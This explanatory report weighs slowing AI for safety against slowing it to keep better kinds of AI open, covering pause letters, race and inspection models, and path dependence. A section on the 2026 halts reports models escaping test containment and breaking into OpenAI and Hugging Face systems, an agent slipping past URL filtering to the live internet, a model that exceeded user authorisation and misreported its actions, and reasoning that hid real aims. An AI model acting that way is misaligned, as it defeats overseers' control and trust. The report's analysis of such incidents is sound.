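# Slowing AI to keep better alternatives open, compared with slowing it for safety

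## Two different reasons for going slowly

For several years, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians have argued that companies and governments should develop artificial intelligence (AI) more slowly. Some want a slowdown, which lowers the pace of development, and others want a pause, which stops part of it for a time, such as the training of the largest new systems. The debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at such work.

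The usual reason for slowing AI is danger. Many people who make this case fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of most of the future's value. Much of their worry is about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A very capable system with other goals might permanently escape human control.

A second reason for going slowly is that the first kind of AI that works may not be the best kind, and once it is in use everywhere, people may never try the better ones. This reason is less often given, but it would hold even if everyone were certain to survive.

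### The arguments in outline

The safety argument, which reached a wide public through an open letter of 2023, has three premises:

1. Advanced AI carries a risk of catastrophe.
2. Extra time lowers that risk.
3. The reduction in risk outweighs what delay costs.

The premise about time needs scrutiny, because an extra year protects nobody unless somebody uses it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that splits its computing power between customers, research on stronger systems, and safety research. In the main scenario, which takes its figures from the judgments of a forecasting group, the strongest system would be about 57 times more dangerous per month than the regulator permits. Safety research has to halve that danger nearly six times, which takes at least 17 months even with every chip working on it. If competition from a rival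 allows thirty months in all, this is feasible, but not if safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured which assumption about productivity is correct.

Gan also distinguishes the danger of having a given system in use, which accumulates each month, from the danger of each step to a stronger system. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months. Without safety research during those months, it leaves the danger from the steps unchanged and increases the danger from use. Even advocates of a slowdown are cautious about how much the extra time would help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for globally enforced limits, acknowledges that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk but might still be too short.

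The lost-opportunity argument, which the researcher Katja Grace sketched in a 2024 essay, has four premises:

1. Several kinds of advanced AI are possible.
2. They lead to futures of different value.
3. Whichever kind comes first makes the others less likely.
4. With more time, people would choose better.

The list does not include catastrophe. The kinds in question might include large language models (systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and act), brain emulations (computer simulations of particular brains, made from scans), and tools that help people think but don't act on their own.

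Even if everyone survives, the future could fall far short of what is possible. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* illustrates this with guesses by its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, that humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will reach less than 10 per cent of the best feasible value. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the expected value would be 8 per cent of the best. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling the quality of the surviving future, with the threats unchanged, would raise it to 16 per cent. MacAskill adds that improving the future is probably harder than securing survival. The figures are also no evidence that slowing AI would improve the future.

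A future stuck permanently at a tenth of its possible value, as in the illustration, has lost most of that value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe under the definition above, even if nobody dies. In that case the lost-opportunity argument becomes a version of the safety argument. It is a separate argument only when the losses are serious but fall short of "most" of the future's possible value.

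The two arguments can also recommend different things. The 2025 proposal for an international agreement lists new ways of building AI, outside today's dominant method, among the dangers to the agreement, because they would probably need far less computing power and so escape its controls. For someone worried about lost opportunities, those other methods are much of the reason to wait. A pause that froze all methods equally might improve safety while leaving the dominant one as far ahead as before.

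### Opportunity cost, in both directions

Opportunity cost is the economic term for the value of the best alternative that somebody gives up by choosing something else. Henderson, in *Opportunity Cost*, gives the example of an evening at the cinema, which costs the price of the ticket plus the pleasure of the book left unread at home. In a second example, a student pays $4,000 for a year's tuition, the state adds a subsidy of $8,000, and the student gives up a job that would have paid $20,000. The true cost of the year is $32,000, and most of it is forgone earnings, which don't appear on any bill.

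Choosing quickly can shut out better kinds of AI, and people then lose what those alternatives would have offered. Because nobody built them, there are no victims to count and no accident to investigate.

Waiting also means that benefits arrive later, and the greatest loss is the lives of those who die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, many of whom sufficiently advanced medicine might have saved. At that rate, about 310 million people die in five years. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. A better surgeon may be available next year, but the patient may not live that long. A five-year delay might account for a fair share of those 310 million deaths, but not all of them, since even a superintelligence would need time to turn research into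 treatment.

How much this matters depends on whose interests count. In this report, a person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what the present generation does. If a better kind of AI would mainly benefit people born centuries from now, a person-affecting view gives that benefit almost no weight but counts the deaths during the wait in full. An impersonal view tends to give the benefit more weight than the deaths, because a lasting improvement affects far more people than a few years' wait does.

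Even on the impersonal view, delay can still be a loss. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what happens if all progress comes a year earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed date, say because the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much higher final quality. If humanity ends because of something civilisation does to itself, the end also comes a year earlier, and people lose a year without gaining one. Delaying all progress by a year would therefore be a loss in the first case and a gain in the second, so we can't assume that sooner is always better or always worse. Slowing AI alone is a different intervention, since it changes the order in which things arrive as well as the date.

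### How an early choice can persist

The lost-opportunity argument depends on the claim that earlier choices or accidents, and not only present conditions, affect what can come later. Economists call this path dependence.

More than half of the world's railway routes, for example, use a track gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* that the engineer George Stephenson knew this width from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and used it for the first modern railways without working out afresh which width was best. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge. None of Stephenson's equipment is still in use, but his gauge is, because new track must fit existing wheels and vice versa. Railways also gain by matching their neighbours, so each new line that adopts the gauge makes it more attractive to the next. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that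 a technology becomes more attractive the more people have already used it.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed with a simple model how this can go wrong. In one version, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. The early favourite gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. The slow starter's payoff begins at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. The two are equal at thirty adoptions, and by ninety the slow starter's payoff would be 31, against the favourite's 19. The slow starter never reaches that point because each person chooses the favourite for its higher immediate payoff.

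A serious objection, made by Liebowitz and Margolis in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, is that people can look ahead. The owner of the slow starter could sell it below cost to early users and earn the money back later. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people miss a better outcome that was both knowable and achievable. They think this third, avoidable kind is rare. They had already disputed its most famous supposed example, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies that put the rival keyboard's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most.

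Liebowitz and Margolis have a strong case on the keyboard. For AI, though, outcomes that people regret but could not have foreseen matter a good deal. Liebowitz and Margolis see no inefficiency in such outcomes, given what people knew at the time. But what people know depends partly on how long they take to find out, and Puffert notes that the cases economists cite usually involve poor foresight, with one technology entrenched before anybody has learned how beneficial the others would have been. More time could let people foresee and avoid some of these errors, though they might also learn nothing from it.

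Lock-in is strong path dependence, in which far fewer outcomes remain likely after some point and leaving the chosen path is difficult or impossible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, adopts a similar definition from the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which lock-in is a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. There is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, because nobody can say exactly how large the drop must be. In AI, ordinary development choices could create this kind of dependence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) mentions the choice of training texts and the constraints that developers add after training, which produce measurable differences in how models behave. These differences may pass to later systems, but that is uncertain.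 Software is easier to replace than railway track, though how much easier is an empirical question.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Path A is a kind of AI that is ready now and worth 50. Path B is another kind, ready in five years and worth 80. Neither carries any risk of catastrophe. Each score counts all value from today onward, so A's 50 includes the 5 it produces in its first five years, and B's 80 accounts for five years of waiting with nothing.

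| | Take A now | Wait for B |
|---|---|---|
| A closes off B | 50 | 80 |
| B stays open | 85 | 80 |

If taking A closes off B, people who rush end up 30 worse off than those who wait. If B stays open, they can enjoy five years of A, then switch to B, and end up 5 better off than those who waited. So B being better than A is not enough reason to wait.

Usually nobody knows which row applies. With these numbers, waiting is better if the chance that A closes off B is more than one in seven. If A's first five years are worth 20, perhaps because it cures diseases quickly, that chance has to exceed 40 per cent. In a case between the rows, where switching from A to B is possible but loses 12, taking A first yields 73, which is 7 less than waiting.

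Waiting can make sense even when B looks no better than A. Suppose A is worth 50, and B will turn out to be worth either 80 or 20 with equal odds, so it also averages 50. Someone who waits to find out takes B if it is worth 80, and otherwise starts A five years late, for 45. That averages 62.5, compared with 50 for starting A now and closing off B. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If starting A didn't close off B, it would be better to start A now and switch if B proved good, which averages 67.5.

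Waiting can also achieve nothing if a rival launches A during the five years or nobody works on B.

So there are three questions to put to any real case:

1. Was there a better alternative?
2. Did speed close it off?
3. Would delay have kept it open at an acceptable price?

The railway gauge shows why we need to ask separately whether a better alternative was lost and whether going slower would have saved it. Most engineers would say there was a better gauge than Stephenson's, and the world largely lost it. But Stephenson seems to have chosen his gauge more out of habit than haste. Five more years would have changed the width of the track only if somebody had used them to compare widths.

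## The safety argument, from the 2023 pause letter to the halts of 2026

People who want to slow AI for safety weigh the chance of catastrophe against what would be lost by waiting. For anyone who counts future generations, the chance of catastrophe matters far more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why in 2003, with what philosophers now call the astronomical waste argument.

### Why a small cut in risk can outweigh a long delay

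Bostrom began with the case for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. A very advanced civilisation might build computers around each star that perform 10^42 operations a second. If simulating one human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, each star could support 10^25 minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If each mind lived for about a century, each century of delay in settling these stars would mean the loss of 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Bostrom repeated the calculation for ten billion people with ordinary bodies around each star, and found that each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

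Bostrom concluded that preventing catastrophe matters more than speed, even though the losses from delay look like an overwhelming reason to go as fast as possible. His reason was that the stars last a very long time. If they remain usable for a billion years, settling them a year late loses about a billionth of the total value. A catastrophe that prevents people from ever settling them loses all of it, so cutting the chance of that catastrophe by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. By the same arithmetic, a five-year pause makes up for the delay if it lowers the risk by five in a billion.

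The conclusion requires that value adds up across people, that it doesn't shrink much for arriving late, and that waiting lowers the risk. By the same arithmetic, a pause that raised the risk by even five in a billion would be a mistake, so for someone with an impersonal view, the case for a pause depends almost entirely on whether delay raises or lowers the risk.

The answer is less clear on a person-affecting view. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that extinction would shorten the life of each person then alive by about 40 years, which is terrible but comparable to continuing tragedies such as poverty and disease. Fast progress might also be those people's only chance of a much longer life. Bostrom quantified this trade-off in 2026.

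The same arithmetic applies to permanent losses other than extinction. If haste made the whole future 1 per cent worse for ever, the loss would equal the expected loss from an extra percentage point of extinction risk, and avoiding it would justify an equally long wait. If people corrected the mistake after a thousand years, however, they would have lost at most a millionth of the future's total value.

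The researcher Matthew Barnett objects that the astronomical waste argument applies much better to an asteroid than to AI. A large enough asteroid would leave no civilisation, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity would presumably build one, perhaps across the same galaxies. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, ought to count the lives of those systems if they are conscious. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a special priority for the human species, which its supporters rarely state or defend. Barnett agrees that the death of everyone alive would be a disaster for those people. But if they are the reason for caution, the treatments they would miss during a delay also count, and Barnett thinks a risk below about 15 per cent could be worth taking for their sake.

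One reply is that AI systems might not be conscious, or might fill the universe with things that have no value. Barnett answers that the uncertainty runs both ways, since an AI civilisation could also turn out better than a human one. This defeats the astronomical waste argument only if the AI civilisation would be worth at least as much as the human one on average. If it were worth 99.9 per cent as much, avoiding a one-percentage-point risk of takeover would still justify ten thousand years of delay. Ignorance is a weak reason to assume the two are worth exactly the same, though if the AI civilisation were worth slightly more, that would count just as heavily against delay. I think Barnett's objection does change the dispute, because if the choice is between two civilisations, people have to ask which future would be better, and not only whether humanity survives.

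### Whether to race

For years this reasoning led people to work on making AI safe and seldom on delaying it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described a community more willing to try to build a perfectly good superintelligence than to ask anyone to stop building a dangerous one. Grace wrote that slowing down could mean reducing AI progress overall, moving people and money away from riskier work, or halting particular kinds of work until researchers could show that they were safe.

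Grace answered the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology with a list of technologies that people have held back, including nuclear energy and human cloning. The list shows that restraint is possible, though not necessarily wise. It also includes vaccines against strep A bacteria. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while about 500,000 people a year died of the infection worldwide.

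A more serious objection is about rivals. If careful developers slow down, careless ones may get there first. Grace examined this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build advanced AI, at a cost of 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth 10. With no risk of catastrophe, building is always the better choice. Now suppose that any building, by one player or both, carries a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs each player 10. One player's average results are then:

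| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player should do what it expects the other to do. If the other builds, building too means losing 6 instead of 10. Two players who trust each other to hold back therefore have no reason to race. With these payoffs, building is best whatever the other player does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 per cent, and never best if it is above 90 per cent. If each player would lose 100 instead of 10 in a catastrophe, the 45 per cent threshold falls to about 8 per cent.

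Grace invented the payoffs and admits that real ones would be different. In a more elaborate model, players divide their effort between safety and speed, and some of the safety research also helps the rival. In one run, the rival puts everything into speed, and unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of destroying everyone and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The other player still does best by putting everything into safety and giving up any hope of winning, because half the benefit of that research reaches the rival's system. This depends on the rival using the research, and Grace concedes that plausible changes to the inputs can reverse the advice. Nobody need die in the mediocre future, but Grace treats it as another result of unsafe AI, not as a separate reason to wait.

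Grace thought that even a year or two of delay could be valuable, because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion might shift enough to secure more time.

### From a six-month pause to a treaty

In March 2023, three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. The signatories asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, with governments imposing it if the developers didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell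 and the businessman Elon Musk.

No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Disagreement about the danger can't fully explain why the laboratories continued, because in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Besides worrying about extinction, the signatories of the March letter asked whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs, and objected to leaving such decisions to unelected company leaders. They also wanted developers to make existing systems more accurate and easier to understand instead of making larger ones. That comes close to asking for a different kind of AI, but the signatories didn't argue that developing AI too quickly would rule out better kinds. Some of the letter's critics wanted a change of direction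 more than a pause.

A pause in training also doesn't stop factories from making chips. When it ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips, and progress may jump. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that the installed stock of computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with the square root of the computing power behind it. At those rates, research at a given level of capability would go about 1.4 times as fast after a six-month pause, and four times as fast after two years.

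In Gan's model, the faster pace is not in itself dangerous, and a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger of every later step to a stronger system by nearly two-thirds. But the model leaves out the time governments and the public need to react, and a sudden jump would give them less time. Grace mentions a related argument for speed, that building systems as soon as they are possible may lead to smoother progress and fewer surprises. Limiting chips as well as training would address much of this objection, but the 2023 letter did not include a limit on chips.

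Safety researchers may also need the newest models. If their work is far more useful when dangerous systems are nearly ready, a developer who can delay only for a limited time should save that delay for later. Grace finds this plausible but leaves the question open. Gan's figures don't settle it either, because Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. The objection is a better reason to delay a pause than to reject one, since researchers can keep studying the strongest models already built.

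Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to write about the dangers of superintelligence, refused to sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the full argument in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, so even a careful developer would lose control of it, and everyone would die, whoever built it first. Their view corresponds to the case in Grace's game where the chance of catastrophe exceeds 90 per cent and nobody should build.

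Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would put the world's most powerful chips under international supervision. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient methods, and they want governments to be willing to destroy a data centre that defies the treaty. Researchers at their institute wrote a more detailed proposal for an international agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track chips.

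Controlling chips answers much of the objection about accumulated computing power. Controlling research could also stop people from looking for better kinds of AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares accept that loss because they expect the alternative to be extinction.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement, which more than 100,000 people have signed. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. Because they set conditions instead of a time limit, the prohibition could last a few years or for ever.

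The condition about public support goes beyond safety. People might believe a superintelligence would be safe but still refuse it because they dislike the future it would bring. The statement's introduction also mentions lost freedom and dignity alongside extinction, and endorses AI tools that could improve health and prosperity. No earlier campaign came closer to the lost-opportunity argument, but the signatories don't claim that building superintelligence too soon would prevent people from building something better.

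### What happens when a leader stops alone

These campaigners all want the main developers to stop together, but one may have to stop first. Gan's model gives an idea of what that developer might lose.

The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying what the leader has discovered. If the leader halts, copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

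The 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's model, though. Gan took it and the six-month gap from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked out how much copying would make them consistent. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader halts. For a six-month gap to take 12 months to close, *u* must be about 3.9, which means that copying supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress. The full model gives 81 per cent. Nobody has measured the real share. Without copying, the catch-up time falls to six months in the simplified version, and to 4.4 months in the full model if the follower has as much computing power as the leader.

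The leader loses much less by slowing down than by halting. In the model, a leader at full speed devotes half its computing power to research and takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it cut research to a little under 1 per cent of its computing power, it would take almost four years and still arrive first. If it cut research to 0.5 per cent, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months. The leader's safety margin also shrinks during a slowdown, which leaves less room for a full halt later.

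In Gan's scenario, pausing reduces risk more than the race objection would suggest. Two countries racing at full speed have an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, which falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and to 27 per cent if both do. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by some defensive action. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it also finishes, the benefit can almost vanish. A 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7 per cent risk on the first assumption and 79 per cent on the second, and Gan gives no evidence for either assumption.

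Gan also asks how long two countries could keep a joint pause going if each might cheat. As computing power grows, the time a secret programme needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors have to find the programme within that time. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and undetected cheating 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection removes the temptation to cheat, because cheating would then also be worth about 2.5 on average. As the time for detection shrinks, achieving that chance takes more inspection, and after about 19 months inspection costs more than cooperation is worth.

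Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause, so supporters of that plan would need much cheaper inspection, a limit on chip growth or some other help. Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, so the 19-month figure is an illustration, not a forecast. A follower that overtakes the leader may still lose. In one run, the follower cheats from the beginning and passes the level at which the leader stopped, but the leader restarts after 36 months and finishes first.

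Both countries in this model move along a single scale of capability. A pause can change which country reaches the end first and how safely, but neither can develop a different kind of AI. The model is therefore useful for judging the race objection, but not for judging whether better alternatives exist.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards for the test, and the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

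In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause it announced on 18 August: this incident, and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

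For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Right after the Hugging Face incident, the company had also stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it restarted that work gradually. When it announced the pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much other work on Astra were still on hold.

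During the pause OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its research systems and extended its monitoring to far more training and testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to stop the activity. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers, and it will keep using that power after the pause ends. It also relies partly on the reasoning that models write down, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, in which this reasoning did not always reflect a model's real aims.

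These events partly support the objection that safety researchers need the newest models, because OpenAI learned about the weakness in its controls by testing very capable ones. But the company then studied the problem with smaller training runs and tests while its largest run was on hold, so it didn't need to keep making larger models to have access to advanced ones.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that all the leading developers, including Anthropic, signed a joint letter on "pacing the frontier". Yet Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary. Axios adds that neither company was stopping altogether. OpenAI says the purpose of pacing is to ensure that safety keeps up with capabilities, through joint action by developers and measures by governments. By that definition, a developer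 with good enough safeguards has no reason to slow down, even if other kinds of AI might go undeveloped as a result.

OpenAI's next pause covered more of its work. On 20 September, an AI agent, a model that takes actions by itself, was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't do this. The company stopped that training run, then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for further gaps.

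While this work was on hold, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. It described full safety cases, as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as a goal to work towards. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with additional safeguards and no internet access when training its most advanced models. Three weeks later, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had fixed a known fault during the pause, but the pause was too short to rule out others.

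In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of its standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous version on two tests, one of keeping to what users had authorised and one of reporting what it had done. The decision stopped one product rather than a stage of research, and OpenAI set no new release date for the model.

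OpenAI had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company released two more GPT-6 models later that month. So the pauses of August and September interrupted a very fast series of releases but did not change its direction. OpenAI's stated reasons were hacking ability, weak containment and untrustworthy behaviour, and it used the time to improve monitoring, alignment and security. It did not give the loss of better alternatives as a reason for any of the three halts.

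## Katja Grace's argument that the first AI future may not be the best

Grace had given that reason more than two years earlier, in an April 2024 essay called *The first future and the best future*. It appeared on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop. The essay has seven sentences and fewer than 200 words, so readers had to work out much of the argument themselves.

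### The seven sentences

Grace begins with the safety argument that slowing AI seems worth trying, to avoid extinction and reach a very good future. Grace then writes that even if there were no chance of extinction, a lot of care might still be worth more than maximal speed.

The safety argument already covers catastrophes short of extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship, so the essay adds a separate reason for caution only where the losses would be smaller.

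Grace argues that the first AI future may not be the best because many are possible, the initial direction probably affects the long-term path, and different paths lead to different outcomes. She adds that the systems people build now will shape the next ones, and that events would go quite differently if the first AI at roughly human level were a brain emulation instead of something like GPT.

Grace's argument requires possible futures to differ a lot in value, which she says only in the last sentence. Few people would deny that many futures are possible, but different futures can be equally good. MacAskill's guess for Forethought is that humanity, if it survives, will reach less than a tenth of the best feasible value. If he is right, the difference in value is more than large enough for Grace's argument.

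The claim about the initial direction also requires that people can tell, at least roughly, where each direction leads. A coin toss can affect who wins a cricket match, but the captain gains nothing by thinking for an hour about whether to call heads. If the effects of the first system are that hard to foresee, waiting won't help.

The effects may also fade over time. Barnett suggested this two months before the essay, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a page of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barnett argued that if nobody can predictably change the values of a distant civilisation, it is better to compare the near-term effects of speed and caution. A commenter, Pablo, replied that the generation that creates AGI surely has more influence than the millionth generation on how many conscious machines exist a trillion years from now. That is plausible, but it could be true even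 if both generations had almost no influence. Pablo agreed that fading is a reasonable default assumption and that anyone who expects an effect to last needs a positive reason.

Grace distinguishes people who want speed from those who just feel powerless to slow anything down. She argues that the people who want speed, who seem to think the risk of bad outcomes is negligible, are also asking to take the first future that anyone can reach. She ends by saying that humanity is arguably on a "rare plateau" from which it could climb very different hills.

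On a plateau, every hill is within reach, but someone halfway up a low hill has to go down before climbing a higher one. Similarly, people seldom give up a technology that works for one that is worse today but might be better later. Grace's argument depends on the plateau being rare, because if people will have the same range of choices in thirty years, they can take what is available now and change course afterwards. Grace offers no evidence that it is rare. Investment in language models may also have already taken people off the plateau, in which case a slowdown might only mean climbing the same hill more slowly.

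Grace never states the remaining claim, that people with more time would choose better. An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose each kind of AI leads to a future worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The first kind to arrive is worth 50 on average, the better of two is worth 67, and the best of five is worth 83. But people get the average of 67 only if they always recognise the better of the two. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, the average is 57. If they choose at random, it is 50, and waiting has gained them nothing. If they are wrong more often than right, perhaps because those with the power to choose prefer whatever benefits themselves, taking the first kind would be better.

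In practice, the first AI future to arrive isn't picked at random. Companies choose what to build partly by what customers will pay for, which is some evidence of its value, and partly by how soon they can build it, which tells us nothing about its value.

### Whether slowness produces care

A reader who had studied the history of technology asked for two steps missing from the argument, which were how going slower produces care and how care produces a better outcome. Nothing in that history had convinced the reader that people must give up some speed to get good results.

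Other readers answered that more time means more information, which usually leads to better choices. One added that first designs are rarely the best and that early conventions often leave people with poor results. That reader's example was the QWERTY keyboard, though the evidence against it is weak.

Whether this answer works depends on how people can get the information. They can get some of it by thinking, arguing and running small trials, and a slowdown gives them more time to do so before they commit themselves. They can get the rest only by building something and living with it. Some opponents of a pause point out that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had plenty of time but no general system to experiment on, so they mostly did theory. Anyone trying to compare two kinds of AI without building some of each would have the same problem.

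Another reader suggested using the delay to find better ways of deciding, such as systematic surveys of people's values or "liquid democracy", in which people vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to somebody they trust. This is at least a mechanism, although no country has used it for a decision this large. People could start on it today without slowing AI, so delay helps only if companies would otherwise settle the matter before voters did.

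The same reader offered human cloning as a technology that would probably have gone badly if developed at full speed. That may be true, but people held cloning back because they thought it was harmful, not because they were waiting for a better kind.

Cars are a more useful case. *Why slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress*, a post on the Progress Forum, uses a "seat belt test" to argue that faster progress would have been safer, because inventing the seat belt ten years earlier would have saved thousands of lives. One commenter replied that it might have been better to wait for seat belts and traffic lights before using cars widely. Another thought that "slow" and "fast" were the wrong terms, and that people should think about how to steer progress and what order things should arrive in.

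Developing seat belts faster or cars more slowly would have made seat belts available before mass motoring, though probably nobody would have worked hard on seat belts with few cars on the road. The comparison raises a difficulty for Grace's argument. If the aim is to have several kinds of AI available before people commit to one, they could speed up the alternatives instead of slowing the leading kind, and nobody would have to wait for the benefits. A slowdown is necessary only where more funding can't speed up the alternatives enough, or where the leading kind would still win too quickly.

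In February 2024, the commenter Emre Kaplan argued on Barnett's page that a 2 per cent better chance of "utopia" instead of "mediocrity" is worth far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner. By the arithmetic of the astronomical waste argument, the better odds outweigh a ten-year delay if mediocrity is half as good as utopia and utopia would last more than a thousand years.

Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress. The commenter Michael_PJ thought that people at the time could not have used the extra information, but that delay might have been right if they could have. A good outcome doesn't show that caution would have been a mistake beforehand.

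It also isn't certain that the result was good. Barnett had written in 2023 that factory farming is so harmful that it may have made industrial civilisation a mistake. The industrial revolution is therefore a poor counterexample to caution, but it doesn't support caution either, because nobody has explained how fifty more years of handlooms would have led people to treat animals better. A real test of Grace's argument would need a case where people knew of a promising alternative to a technology and lost it by hurrying.

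### Why AI might be different

One reader asked why, if slowness is good for AI, we shouldn't slow every technology. Other technologies matter less, but they could do less good as well as less harm, so the size of the stakes can't explain why only AI should go slowly.

This is correct. In the invented choice between paths A and B, waiting was better if the chance that A closed off B was more than one in seven, and multiplying all the scores by a thousand doesn't change that threshold.

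Another reader gave a better reason: AI may leave people less chance, and perhaps much less time, to change direction and learn from their mistakes than they usually have with a new technology. That would make A more likely to close off B, which does affect the decision. But the reader presented this as an expectation, without evidence. A third reader, who had some sympathy with Grace, thought worries about lock-in might be somewhat exaggerated.

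Barnett also doubts that society's values will ever become fixed. Even if they do, Barnett points out, people who speed up AI may influence which values become permanent, for example by spreading the idea that a larger population is good. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only caution has lasting effects, and it also gives people a reason to examine the direction of AI before they accelerate it.

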